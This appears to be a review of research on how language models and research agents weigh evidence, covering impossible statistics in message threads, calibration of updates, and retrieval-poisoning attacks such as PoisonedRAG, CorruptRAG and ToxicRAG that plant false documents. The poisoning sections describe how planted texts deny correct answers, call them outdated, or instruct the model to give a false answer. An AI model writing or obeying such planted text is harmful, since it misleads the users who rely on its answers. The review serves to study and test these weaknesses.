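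The irrelevant explanation lowered the model's confidence and reduced its accuracy by 14 points. Irrelevant text had a smaller effect on GPT-4o's accuracy on trivia questions, which fell from 94.0% to 93.5%.

The last row shows what Kim and colleagues call coincidental evidence, which reaches the right answer by luck or bad reasoning. GPT-3.5-turbo stated less confidence after reading a guess than after a sound explanation, but it answered correctly just as often, so it evidently followed the guess. On maths problems, the coincidental evidence was faulty working with a correct final answer. After reading it, GPT-3.5-turbo stated 98.8% confidence, compared with 99.8% after sound working. GPT-4o stated 83.0%, less than the 92.4% it stated with no working to read.

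GPT-4o's accuracy was also much lower after faulty working (54%) than after sound working (97%). The lower accuracy may be a sign of care, since a reader who spots a mistake has reason to distrust the result. Such care couldn't improve a model's score, because the faulty working always ended in the correct answer and a model that copied it would get full marks. A fairer test would include faulty working that ends in a wrong answer.

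### Impossible statistics in a message thread

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models check a source's statistics when several sources disagree. They ran more than a million trials on six main models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

Each trial is a workplace message thread. In one setting, an investment team discusses what share of a company's customers stay with it. A senior partner, a bank and one of the company's customers each give a figure, an analyst gives another, and the partner asks the AI assistant for its best estimate. The other two settings concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. In the main comparison, the analyst disagrees with everyone else and only the analyst's message changes. It can contain any of the following:

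- a bare figure;
- the figure and a suitable method, with valid statistics, impossible statistics or none;
- the figure and technical jargon from an unsuitable method, with or without statistics.

In the investment setting, the analyst reports that 75% of customers stay, based on 2,400 accounts. The valid version adds a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%. The impossible version gives 74.97% to 75.03%. For a simple proportion, the standard error is

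√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.0088

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 73.3% to 76.7%, which is about 3.5 points wide. The reported interval is 0.06 points wide, which would require about 8 million accounts. The valid interval is wider than 3.5 points, which is acceptable because the analyst mentions a correction for multiple comparisons. Such a correction widens an interval, and nothing in the message could make one 58 times narrower.

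Pradhan and Goley measure the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

The index is 0 if the model adopts the others' average and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In one trial, the analyst gave 49% with an interval of 48.97% to 49.03%, and the others averaged about 82%. Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning but settled on 52% to 55%, which gives an index of 0.82 to 0.91, so the suspicion made little difference to its estimate.

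Across the six models and three settings, the index averaged 0.56 with valid statistics and 0.51 with impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley's main result is that adding impossible statistics to a method description increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. This implies that valid statistics added about 0.17 to the index and impossible ones about 0.12. The method description itself had a larger effect than either. Jargon from an unsuitable method added very little, so the models responded to whether a method sounded right for the question.

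The effect also appeared when the researchers asked which source was most credible instead of asking for a number. The models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for the analyst with a bare figure.

### Whether the models could see the flaw

Pradhan and Goley argue that the models can detect these flaws but don't use that ability in the thread. To support this, they showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to look for problems as a statistical reviewer. The models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw.

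In the investment setting, the models identified the flaw 95% to 100% of the time. In the disease setting, the flaw was a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements too noisy to correlate above about 0.75. Five models identified it in 75% to 97% of reviews, while GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%.

In the advertising setting, the rate was between 0% and 23%. The analyst there reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment across 14 regions. A permutation test would compare the result with what every possible choice of seven regions would have given. There are 3,432 such choices, so the test can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But the reported figure is impossible only if the analyst used a permutation test, which the message doesn't mention.

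The argument therefore works best for the investment setting, where several models did rather well. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, averaged over every pattern of agreement among the sources. With equal weighting, the analyst's share would be 25%.

| Model | Method without statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
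| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |

Pradhan and Goley write that a rational agent should find impossible statistics no more credible than no statistics. The first three models met that standard almost exactly. Under a stricter standard, the share would fall below its value in the first column, because an analyst who reports an impossible interval may have got the 75% wrong too. Opus 4.5 met something like this stricter standard when asked to name the most credible source, choosing the analyst 98% of the time with valid statistics, 94% with none and 52% with impossible ones.

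In the advertising and disease settings, impossible statistics gave the analyst at least as much influence as valid ones, and usually more. One would expect this from a reader who doesn't see the flaw, because a smaller p-value or a higher correlation looks like stronger evidence. But failing to see the flaw can't explain the disease results for the five models that usually found it in isolation, which are the best support for Pradhan and Goley's argument.

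Even there, the reviewer prompt differs from the thread in two ways. It leaves out the other sources, and it includes an instruction to look for errors, while the thread contains only a request for an estimate. Giving the model the analyst's message alone and asking for an estimate would show which difference matters.

In the investment setting, the models' written reasoning included doubts about the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials, but in roughly half to three quarters of those trials the model still endorsed the analyst. GPT-5.4's reasoning wasn't available. Another language model classified the reasoning, but not very reliably. When a human also classified a sample of 100 traces, at least one of them marked 32 as questioning the source, but both marked only 13.

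Some ordinary credibility cues in the thread also varied. Mentioning a conflict of interest changed the average index by less than 0.03 in every model, and signs of the partner's seniority had even less effect. The disclosures were indirect, such as "They came in on the B", meaning that the customer company had invested in an earlier funding round. Some concerned the analyst and others concerned the rival sources, so opposite effects may have cancelled out in the average.

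### Looking inside two of the models

Pradhan and Goley used probes to test whether Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 represent the flaw internally. A probe is a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. The researchers trained each probe on one setting and tested it on another to see whether it had learned a general feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

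In the thread, a probe for telling suitable methods from unsuitable ones scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for telling valid statistics from impossible ones scored 0.52 in Qwen and 0.56 in OLMo, but 0.87 and 0.88 when the models read the analyst's message alone. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models register whether the numbers are valid, but that the thread suppresses this signal.

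The high scores need careful interpretation because, in isolation, a probe that was consistently wrong counted as consistently right. Probes trained on the disease messages got every investment and advertising comparison backwards, so their score of 0.00 became 1.00. They had clearly detected some difference between the two versions, but it wasn't a shared sign of invalidity. One possible difference is the tiny p-value, which appears in the impossible investment and advertising messages but not in the disease ones.

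The signal didn't vanish in the thread either. A probe trained and tested within the investment setting still separated valid from impossible intervals almost perfectly in OLMo, with a score of 0.995. But the signal there didn't carry over to other settings.

The researchers also tested whether the analyst's text drives the estimate. They scrambled that text inside Qwen by adding random noise, then restored the original values one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate came back. Valid and impossible statistics gave nearly identical results. When other sources agreed with the analyst, the text had little effect, whether its statistics were valid or impossible. But Qwen's average index was 0.24 for both valid and impossible statistics, so these results may not apply to Opus 4.5, which did discount the impossible interval.

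OLMo's developers have released versions from several stages of its training, so Pradhan and Goley could check when the weakness appeared. Between the first and last of four stages, the difference in index between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

### Asking models to check the numbers

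The researchers tried three additions to the prompt. A general instruction to evaluate all sources critically had little effect. A statistical one told the model to verify that each source's statistics were internally consistent. The third listed specific checks, including whether an interval's width fits the sample size and whether a correlation exceeds what the measurements allow. This checklist is a best case, since its writer must know in advance what kind of flaw to expect.

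Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces only blanket scepticism. The table shows the index before and after adding the checklist, calculated from the changes they report.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 → 0.28 |
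| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.11 |

The gap in reliance on the analyst between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, so "blanket scepticism" doesn't seem the right description. Opus 4.5's reliance fell by 0.39 with impossible statistics and by 0.18 with valid ones. The drop with valid statistics is a real drawback, but most of the scepticism was directed at the impossible ones, as it should be. GPT-5.4's reliance barely fell with valid statistics. Qwen and OLMo relied on the analyst more in both cases, the opposite of scepticism, though the increase was larger with valid statistics.

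Pradhan and Goley set a stricter test, which requires a prompt to reduce trust in impossible statistics without reducing trust in valid ones. Haiku 4.5 technically passes, but its reliance on impossible statistics fell by only 0.01. The paper gives no margins of error for these changes, so the smaller ones may be noise.

The statistical prompt seems to offer the better trade-off for Opus 4.5. It reduced reliance on impossible statistics by 0.24 and on valid ones by only 0.05, and nobody had to name the flaw. In the other five models, it reduced reliance on both by similar amounts.

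Whether either prompt is worth using depends on how common impossible statistics are. Suppose that losing a point of reliance on valid statistics does as much harm as keeping a point of reliance on impossible ones. For Opus 4.5, the checklist then does more good than harm only if more than about 32% of the statistics it reads are impossible, and the statistical prompt only if more than about 17% are. Few workplaces can have rates that high, so Pradhan and Goley's pessimism about prompting may be right in practice even though the models did become more discerning.

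### Weighing real experimental results

Sound evidence can also have little bearing on the question. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a test from published data on drug effects in cancer cells, genes that cancer cells need to survive, and genetic variants linked to human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model gives the probability that the hypothesis is true at the start and again after each of up to 16 related results, such as the same drug's effect on other cells. The right answer comes from the experiment that tests the hypothesis directly, and the model is not shown that result.

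The researchers measure updates in decibans, a logarithmic unit:

update in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(posterior odds / prior odds)

A likelihood ratio of 10 equals 10 decibans, and a ratio of 2 equals about 3. Moving from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, so it is an update of about 3 decibans. Decibans from successive results add up, and the total doesn't depend on the model's starting probability.

| Model | Total movement towards the truth | Same movement from 50% | Brier score |
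|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no reasoning | 4.37 decibans | 73% | 0.334 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 3.65 decibans | 70% | 0.177 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.39 decibans | 58% | 0.277 |

The researchers made the Ibis0 family of models by training this Qwen3 model to give accurate probabilities on such hypotheses. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

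Qwen3 moved furthest towards the truth but still had the worst Brier score. Its updates were much larger than the evidence justified. When it raised the odds of a hypothesis by 10 decibans, the real odds were only about 1.3 decibans higher than for hypotheses it had not updated. Igoe and colleagues express this as a slope of 0.13, where 1 would be ideal. Every model they tested had a slope below 1, and only one version of Ibis0, at 0.89, had a margin of error that included 1. Random variation between a model's answers makes the problem look worse than it is, because the researchers sampled each probability only once in this part of the study.

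Claude Opus 5 also overreacted to individual results, even though its total movement was the smallest in the study. Both can be true because large updates in opposite directions can cancel out.

Opus 5's Brier score was worse than it would have been if the model had always answered 50%, partly because of the test's design. The researchers chose the hypotheses so that half were true, although true and false hypotheses are not equally common in the underlying data, and the models' probabilities were generally too low. Telling models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but made them worse at ranking true hypotheses above false ones. Opus 5 ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about 75% of the time, so it could partly tell them apart.

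The models generally updated in the right direction, up for supporting results and down for conflicting ones, and changed little for inconclusive ones. They were worse at judging relevance. Biologists had ranked the types of evidence by how directly they bear on the hypothesis. In the drug data, the rank correlation between this ranking and the size of the updates was only 0.07 for Qwen3 without reasoning, and training raised it to 0.22. Opus 5 gave too much weight to genome-wide summaries relative to measurements closer to the hypothesis. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the biologists' ranking may partly explain the mismatch.

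Each result in this test comes from a real study and appears in a standard format, so the test varies relevance and outcome but not the quality of the work. Igoe and colleagues suggest using the same approach for missing methods, conflicts of interest and other signs of a study's quality. A tester could begin by giving some of the results an impossible statistic, like the analyst's interval, and measuring how many decibans the update shrinks by.

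## Testing retrieval systems with planted false documents

In a RAG system, a search step selects the evidence the model reads, so anyone who can add text to the searched collection can influence what the model sees. A planted document is a text added to make the system give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, such as "Tim Cook" when a user asks who runs OpenAI. The attacker can't change the model, its instructions or the user's question, but may be able to edit a Wikipedia article, put up a website or, as an employee, add a page to a company's records.

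Tests with planted false documents usually measure an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer.

### Retrieval and adoption

An attack succeeds only if the search step retrieves the planted document and the model then adopts its answer:

attack success rate = share retrieved × share adopted once retrieved

If the search retrieves the planted document for 90% of the questions and the model adopts its false answer in 70% of those cases, the success rate is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A system with 70% retrieval and 90% adoption has the same success rate, although its model is much easier to mislead. If better search cuts retrieval in the first system from 90% to 45%, the success rate halves, but the model still adopts the false answer in 70% of the cases where the document is retrieved. Testers need to measure the adoption rate separately because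 only that rate shows how a model weighs evidence.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, compared their attack with others that met only one of the two conditions. Texts that matched the question but contained no false claim filled every retrieved slot, yet the system gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts optimised only to steer the model were never retrieved and succeeded 2% of the time.

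### Early tests with false Wikipedia passages

Older question-answering systems copy a phrase from a retrieved passage and can't answer from memory. Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, tested five such systems on a million Wikipedia passages. They added false versions of some passages, written by paid workers or by a small language model.

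The best of the five, DeBERTa-V3, answered 62% of questions exactly right on the clean collection. Its accuracy fell to 58% with the workers' passages, which didn't target particular questions, and to 30% with passages that did, though these made up only about 1% of the collection.

Pan and colleagues also found that, with the targeted passages in the collection, a false answer appeared among the top five search results for 73% of questions, and the share of questions with the true passage there fell from 76% to 46%. Planted text can therefore do harm by displacing true passages, even when the model doesn't adopt the false answer. A more accurate search method raised accuracy on the clean collection to 68% but didn't help under attack, when accuracy was 29%.

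In another experiment, the researchers skipped the search step and gave each system the true passage with either three false versions of it or three unrelated passages. DeBERTa-V3 scored 87% with the unrelated passages and 75% with the false ones. People's scores fell further, from 87% to 69%, as they had little basis for choosing between the versions except which one sounded right.

Large language models made false documents easy to produce. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that misinformation deliberately written with these models significantly reduced the accuracy of question-answering systems.

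### Five planted texts in five slots

Zou and colleagues introduced PoisonedRAG, an attack that later work usually uses for comparison. They tested it on three standard question sets: Natural Questions; HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts; and MS-MARCO, which draws on web pages. The collections the system searched hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. The researchers used 100 questions from each set and planted five texts for each question. The system retrieved the five texts that most closely matched the question.

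Even when the attacker had no access to the search method, the attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions across eight models from 2023, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2.

The planted texts filled 96% of the retrieved slots on Natural Questions, 100% on HotpotQA and 89% on MS-MARCO. In most cases, then, the retrieved text contained nothing that contradicted the false answer, and the model's only basis for rejecting it was what it had learned in training. It may not have learned the right answer either, since the system with PaLM 2 answered only 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly without any attack.

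Whether the models were wrong to follow five agreeing texts depends on how independent the texts seemed. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 80%, there is only one alternative, and each text favors that alternative with a likelihood ratio of 4. Five independent texts would reduce the probability of the true answer to 0.4%. If all five share an origin, they count as one report, and the probability falls only to 50%. Here one attacker was behind all five, but the models couldn't directly know that.

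With one planted text and two true ones, the same arithmetic gives the true answer a probability of 94%. If the planted text looks no more credible than the others, a model that still adopts the false answer has weighed the evidence badly.

### One planted text per question

Later attacks plant a single text per question, which leaves room for other evidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced one called CorruptRAG in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Its planted text presents the correct answer as outdated. When they restricted PoisonedRAG to one text, its success rate fell to between 52% and 83% on models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, while CorruptRAG reached 84% to 98%. The search retrieved nearly every planted text for both attacks, so CorruptRAG did better because the models adopted its false answer more often.

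*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested a text of at most 100 words that names the correct answer and explains it away as a mistake. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used an invented story about how the accepted answer changed. The table gives results for one model from each study.

| Study | Planted texts per question | Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
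| Zou and colleagues | 5 | GPT-4 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | GPT-4o | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | 1 | GPT-5.5 | 44% | 44% | 31% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | Qwen3 4B | 91% | 78% | 62% |

Success rates from different studies aren't comparable, so the table doesn't show that models improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. Zhurekbay and colleagues ran the version of CorruptRAG in the second row on GPT-4o, with the same question sets and number of retrieved texts, and got success rates of 44%, 57% and 36%, compared with 85%, 89% and 88%.

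Part of this gap may come from the choice of questions, because Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only those that the system answered correctly without an attack, but that can't explain all of it. Suppose GPT-4o would have answered 70 of the 100 Natural Questions items correctly, as PaLM 2 did. Even if the attack succeeded on all of the other 30, its 85 successes would include at least 55 of those 70, or 79%, still far above 44%. The wording of the planted texts or of the prompt may account for the rest, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies.

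ToxicRAG's results on MS-MARCO show why retrieval and adoption should be reported separately. The last column of the table below divides the success rate by the retrieval rate for Llama 3 8B. AuthChain is an earlier attack that relies on invented expert support.

| Attack, one text per question | Planted text in top five | Success rate | Adopted once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 37% | 42% |
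| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 83% | 28% | 34% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded | 83% | 58% | 70% |
| AuthChain | 77% | 53% | 69% |
| ToxicRAG | 66% | 62% | 94% |

The search retrieved ToxicRAG's texts least often, but the model almost always adopted their claims when they were retrieved. ToxicRAG could therefore become much more successful if its texts were retrieved more often, while PoisonedRAG would gain little. The adoption figures are minimums, because Lu and colleagues counted a retrieval whenever any planted text appeared, even one written for a different question.

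### Claims that other sources are outdated

Of these studies, the one by Zhurekbay and colleagues has the best comparison of different kinds of false text and is the only one that includes models from 2026. The table averages its results over the three question sets.

| Model | Plain assertion | Invented authority | Correct answer denied | Correct answer "outdated" | Instruction to give the false answer |
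|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 85% | 90% | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 52% | 46% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 69% | 84% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 40% | 79% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% | 37% |

The search happens before the model sees anything, so differences between models in the same column come mainly from adoption. The last column measures whether models obey a document's instructions more than whether they believe its claims, and GPT-5.2 obeyed almost every time.

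GPT-5.5 resisted denials and invented authorities better than GPT-5.2 did, but claims that the correct answer was outdated still worked on it 79% of the time. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can use its memory to reject a false claim about a settled fact, but not to rule out a change since its training. This explanation seems plausible, although DeepSeek-V4-flash was no more susceptible to the "outdated" claim than to a denial.

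It is reasonable to be somewhat open to such claims, because a page reporting a real change would look much the same. But if a change has a prior probability of 10% or less, a single page with a likelihood ratio of 4, like the source in the earlier examples, would still leave the claim more likely false than true.

Many benchmark questions concern facts that are very unlikely to change. One is how many episodes the television series *Chicago Fire* had in the season that ended in 2016. Someone might correct a miscount, but no event after the model's training could change the number. Testers could separate these questions from ones whose answers change, such as who runs a company.

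They should also plant some true updates, because blanket scepticism would earn a perfect score against CorruptRAG.

### Whether the model saw contrary evidence

Even when only one false text is planted, the other retrieved texts may not include any relevant true ones. Before planting anything, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini how many of the top five texts were relevant to each of 50 Natural Questions items. For most questions, it counted fewer than three. The planted text in their main experiment may therefore have appeared with only one or two true texts, or none, and they don't break down the success rate by that number.

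In ToxicRAG's test, planted texts faced even less competition from genuine ones. Its Natural Questions collection held about 120 genuine passages for 100 questions, or little more than one each, alongside 100 planted ones. Nearly half of the texts the system retrieved were planted, and many of those were presumably written for other questions. The high success rate therefore doesn't show that one false text can outweigh several true ones.

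The clearest evidence that models weigh sources badly comes from experiments that add genuine text to the planted text. Zhurekbay and colleagues gave two small models from 2024 the planted text alone or with 19 genuine passages from the search results. With the added passages, the attack's success rate rose from 87% to 93% in Mistral 7B and fell only from 86% to 83% in Llama 3.1 8B. If the models had been weighing the planted text against the rest, the true passages among those 19 should have lowered the rate noticeably. The planted text's position among the first five passages also made little difference.

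CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same when Zhang and colleagues increased the number of retrieved texts from 5 to 30. The extra texts may not have added much contrary evidence, though, since lower-ranked results are often irrelevant. When the researchers instead added correct knowledge as a defence, the success rate in GPT-4o-mini fell from 69% to 14% for PoisonedRAG's single text, but only from 95% to 81% for the reworded CorruptRAG text. So this model weighed a plain assertion against the evidence, but mostly accepted a text that gave a reason to disregard that evidence.

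The share of planted text seems to matter too. In *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), an undefended system retrieved 50 texts, at most five of them planted for the question. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack succeeded on 67%, 87% and 64% of questions in the three sets. Zou and colleagues had reported 92%, 98% and 89% for GPT-3.5 when five planted texts could fill all five slots. The other texts may have diluted the attack, but the two studies used different collections. Success on most questions is still a poor result for the system when at least nine in ten texts come from elsewhere.

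It is less clear how much a model's prior knowledge protects it. Averaged over the three question sets, DenialRAG succeeded 84% of the time on the four cheaper models and 53% on the four stronger ones. The stronger models probably know more of the answers, but they may also be better at spotting suspicious texts. ClashEval found that models switched to a document's answer less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their own first answer.

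None of these planting studies reports how the model answered each question before it saw any documents. Zhurekbay and colleagues did check that the system could answer correctly without the attack, but it had retrieved documents to help it, so the check doesn't show what the model itself knew.

A cleaner test of adoption would leave out the search. The tester would record the model's answer before showing it any texts, then show it one planted text alongside zero to four true ones, and plot how often it adopts the false claim against the number of true texts. The rate would fall steeply if the model responds to contrary evidence and stay flat if it doesn't.

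### What the benchmarks leave out

The attacker in these tests knows the target questions in advance, but someone who wants to mislead the public about a company or a medicine has to guess what people will ask. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 studies published up to April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 31 focus on targeting unknown future questions or extracting unknown records. Only one of the 15 studies that mainly evaluate systems focuses on such targets.

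CorruptRAG can succeed without the attacker knowing the exact wording of the user's question. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the question before the search, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell by only five or six percentage points. A different question about the same fact is harder for the attacker, which is partly why the researchers designed the reworded version of their attack.

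Small collections make planted documents too easy to retrieve. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG used full collections of millions of texts, but the largest collection in ToxicRAG's main test had fewer than 10,000 genuine passages, so Lu and colleagues warn against applying their results to the full collections. Searching a whole collection would most directly affect the retrieval rate, but it could also retrieve more true passages and so lower adoption of the false claims.

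Scoring often overstates the attack's success. Zou et al. and Zhurekbay et al. count a success whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response. A model that writes "one page gives 24 episodes, but the correct number is 23" would count as deceived, although this is close to an ideal answer. When Zou et al. checked their scores by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions dropped from 97% to 92%. The error could be larger for newer models if they discuss conflicting sources more often.

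ToxicRAG uses a language model instead of string matching to judge answers, and it excludes questions on which the system already gave the false answer. However, the judge is the same model that wrote the planted texts. Each result also comes from a single run of 100 questions, so it can vary a good deal. ToxicRAG's success rate with Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions was 88% in the main test but 71% in a later one with apparently the same settings. That 17-point difference is much larger than its 5-point lead over the next-best attack.

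Most importantly for judging source credibility, these benchmarks give models little information about where a text came from. ToxicRAG's system joins the retrieved passages, so the model's input includes any authorities a planted text invents but no independent record of who published it. A tester could attach the true publisher and date to every passage, including the planted one, and measure whether the model adopts the false claim less often when it comes from an unknown site and the true claims come from established sources. Some planted texts should also contain true claims from unknown sites, to detect whether the model rejects every claim from such sites.

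## Testing research agents and search products on the open web

A research agent is a language model that runs its own searches, reads the results and decides what to look up next. Unlike a system that searches once and has to answer from those results, it could respond to a doubtful claim by looking for a second source. Two benchmarks published in July 2026 test whether agents do this, and reporters have tried simpler tests on commercial search products.

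### One false document against the underlying records

*DRNOISE* (2026) describes 100 tasks that use fictional business records. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer. The agent has to match supplier codes to names, look up when certificates expire, and compare the shipments' scheduled and actual arrival times. These steps lead to Brindle Components. A second set of records, from accounts payable and the factory gate, leads to the same company.

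Each agent attempts every task twice, with the same question, true records, background documents and search tool. The second time, the collection also contains one false document that states a wrong answer directly. For the supplier question, this document is a short trade-magazine review that names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions. It reads like an ordinary article and contains no instructions to the agent.

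| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 6% | 61% |

The last column gives the share of tasks on which a model adopted the false document's answer, counting only tasks it had solved without that document. The figures are averages of three runs. Qwen3-32B lost few points only because it solved few of the tasks even without the false document. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell in a different agent program, MiroFlow, from 70% to 22%.

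Unlike the systems in most tests with planted documents, these agents had already solved the tasks using the same records. In the run the researchers examined most closely, GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record on every task. But it averaged 4.5 searches with the false document present, compared with 7.1 without it, and the share of tasks on which it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%.

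The researchers call this pattern verification inertia, meaning that once a direct answer is available, agents don't reliably keep gathering records, comparing them with that answer and acting on what they find. The term covers two different failures, both of which appear in GPT-5.4's transcripts. On a question about a code name, it searched twice, found records that left both the true and the false answer possible, and gave the false one. On another supplier question, it searched nine times and found that the supplier in the false document had delivered a shipment at 12:06 that was due at 11:30. It had also found everything it needed to identify the right supplier but still gave the wrong name.

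The second failure is much harder to excuse. Suppose three suppliers are at first equally likely to be the correct answer, and a trade review is right 90% of the time. An agent that accepts the review's answer, having found nothing against it, will also be right 90% of the time. Whether it should keep searching depends on how serious a mistake would be. But once the agent has seen the record of the late delivery, the review can be right only if the record is wrong. The researchers chose these transcripts by hand, so they don't show which failure is more common.

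Incomplete searching probably accounts for most of the errors. When the researchers put all the records in the prompt, GPT-5.4 got 91 of 100 answers right despite the false document, so it must have correctly answered at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had switched. But some of those failures may have come from badly chosen search terms rather than from stopping too soon.

Even a modest tendency to stop can do a lot of damage. In the researchers' simplest model, finding the evidence that refutes the false answer takes *m* further steps, and the agent stops before each one with probability *s*. It then gives the false answer with probability

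1 − (1 − s)^m

An agent with a 20% chance of stopping before each of five steps has a 67% chance of stopping before it completes them all. A higher limit on searches wouldn't help an agent that has already stopped. The agents in the main test could make up to 100 tool calls but used far fewer on average.

The researchers then changed the conditions for GPT-5.4. These figures come from single runs, so the first row differs slightly from the averages above.

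| Change | Correct with the false document | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 84% |
| Instruction to check the answer against the evidence | 28% | 69% |
| Instruction to trust records over summaries that conflict with them | 67% | 20% |
| A report stating the true answer in place of one set of records | 63% | 36% |
| All records in the prompt, no searching | 91% | 8% |

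The instruction to trust records works well partly because its writers knew what the false documents looked like, as they acknowledge. In this benchmark, a summary that contradicts the records is always wrong, so an agent loses nothing by distrusting every summary, but in a real company a later report may correct an error in the records. The result for the true report is also less impressive than it looks, because an agent that found both reports and picked one at random would be right about half the time.

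The type of source made a difference only when the source was very weak. GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 84% of tasks when that answer came from a trade review, 83% when it came from an official audit report, and 54% when it came from an anonymous forum post. The forum post was also worded more tentatively, so the source may not explain the whole drop.

### False conclusions in research reports

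People often use research agents to write long reports, where a false claim can become one of many findings. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this risk on 100 research questions. For each question they prepared a false conclusion, and a language model wrote documents to support it. One question was how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. According to the false documents, a 2024 release of the chemistry program Gaussian solves the problem with a new command, which 92% of research groups in the field already use.

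The researchers inserted these documents into the search results of two open-source agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker. They ran each program on three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. The false-conclusion adoption rate is the share of completed reports that endorse the false conclusion. It excludes reports that only mention or refute the conclusion, which attack success rates often count by mistake. A language model judged the reports and agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

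Without a false document, no report endorsed the false conclusion. With one, 54.7% did, on average across the six combinations of program and model.

| What the researchers varied | Average adoption rate |
|---|---|
| Number of false documents | one 54.7%, three 61.0%, five 58.3% |
| Publisher's authority | high 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
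| Place in the search results | top 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |
| Time of first appearance | first search 40.5%, later searches 44.2%, after the last search 85.5% |

The agents rightly trusted authoritative publishers more, but only slightly. Documents from low-authority publishers, which included an enthusiasts' forum, still misled the agents in nearly half of the reports. The effect of style is harder to interpret because the papers were longer and more detailed than the posts, and detailed methods and results would be stronger evidence if they were genuine. The comparison of publishers avoids this problem because the researchers asked for equally good writing at every level of authority.

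The weak effect of search rank is reasonable, since a page's rank is poor evidence of whether it is true. The weak effect of extra documents is stranger, because all the documents for a question made the same claims but were attributed to different institutions. If the agents took them for independent sources, they should have found five more convincing than one, and if they suspected a common origin, they had reason to doubt them all. The nearly flat rate suggests that they neither treated the documents as independent evidence nor suspected a common origin.

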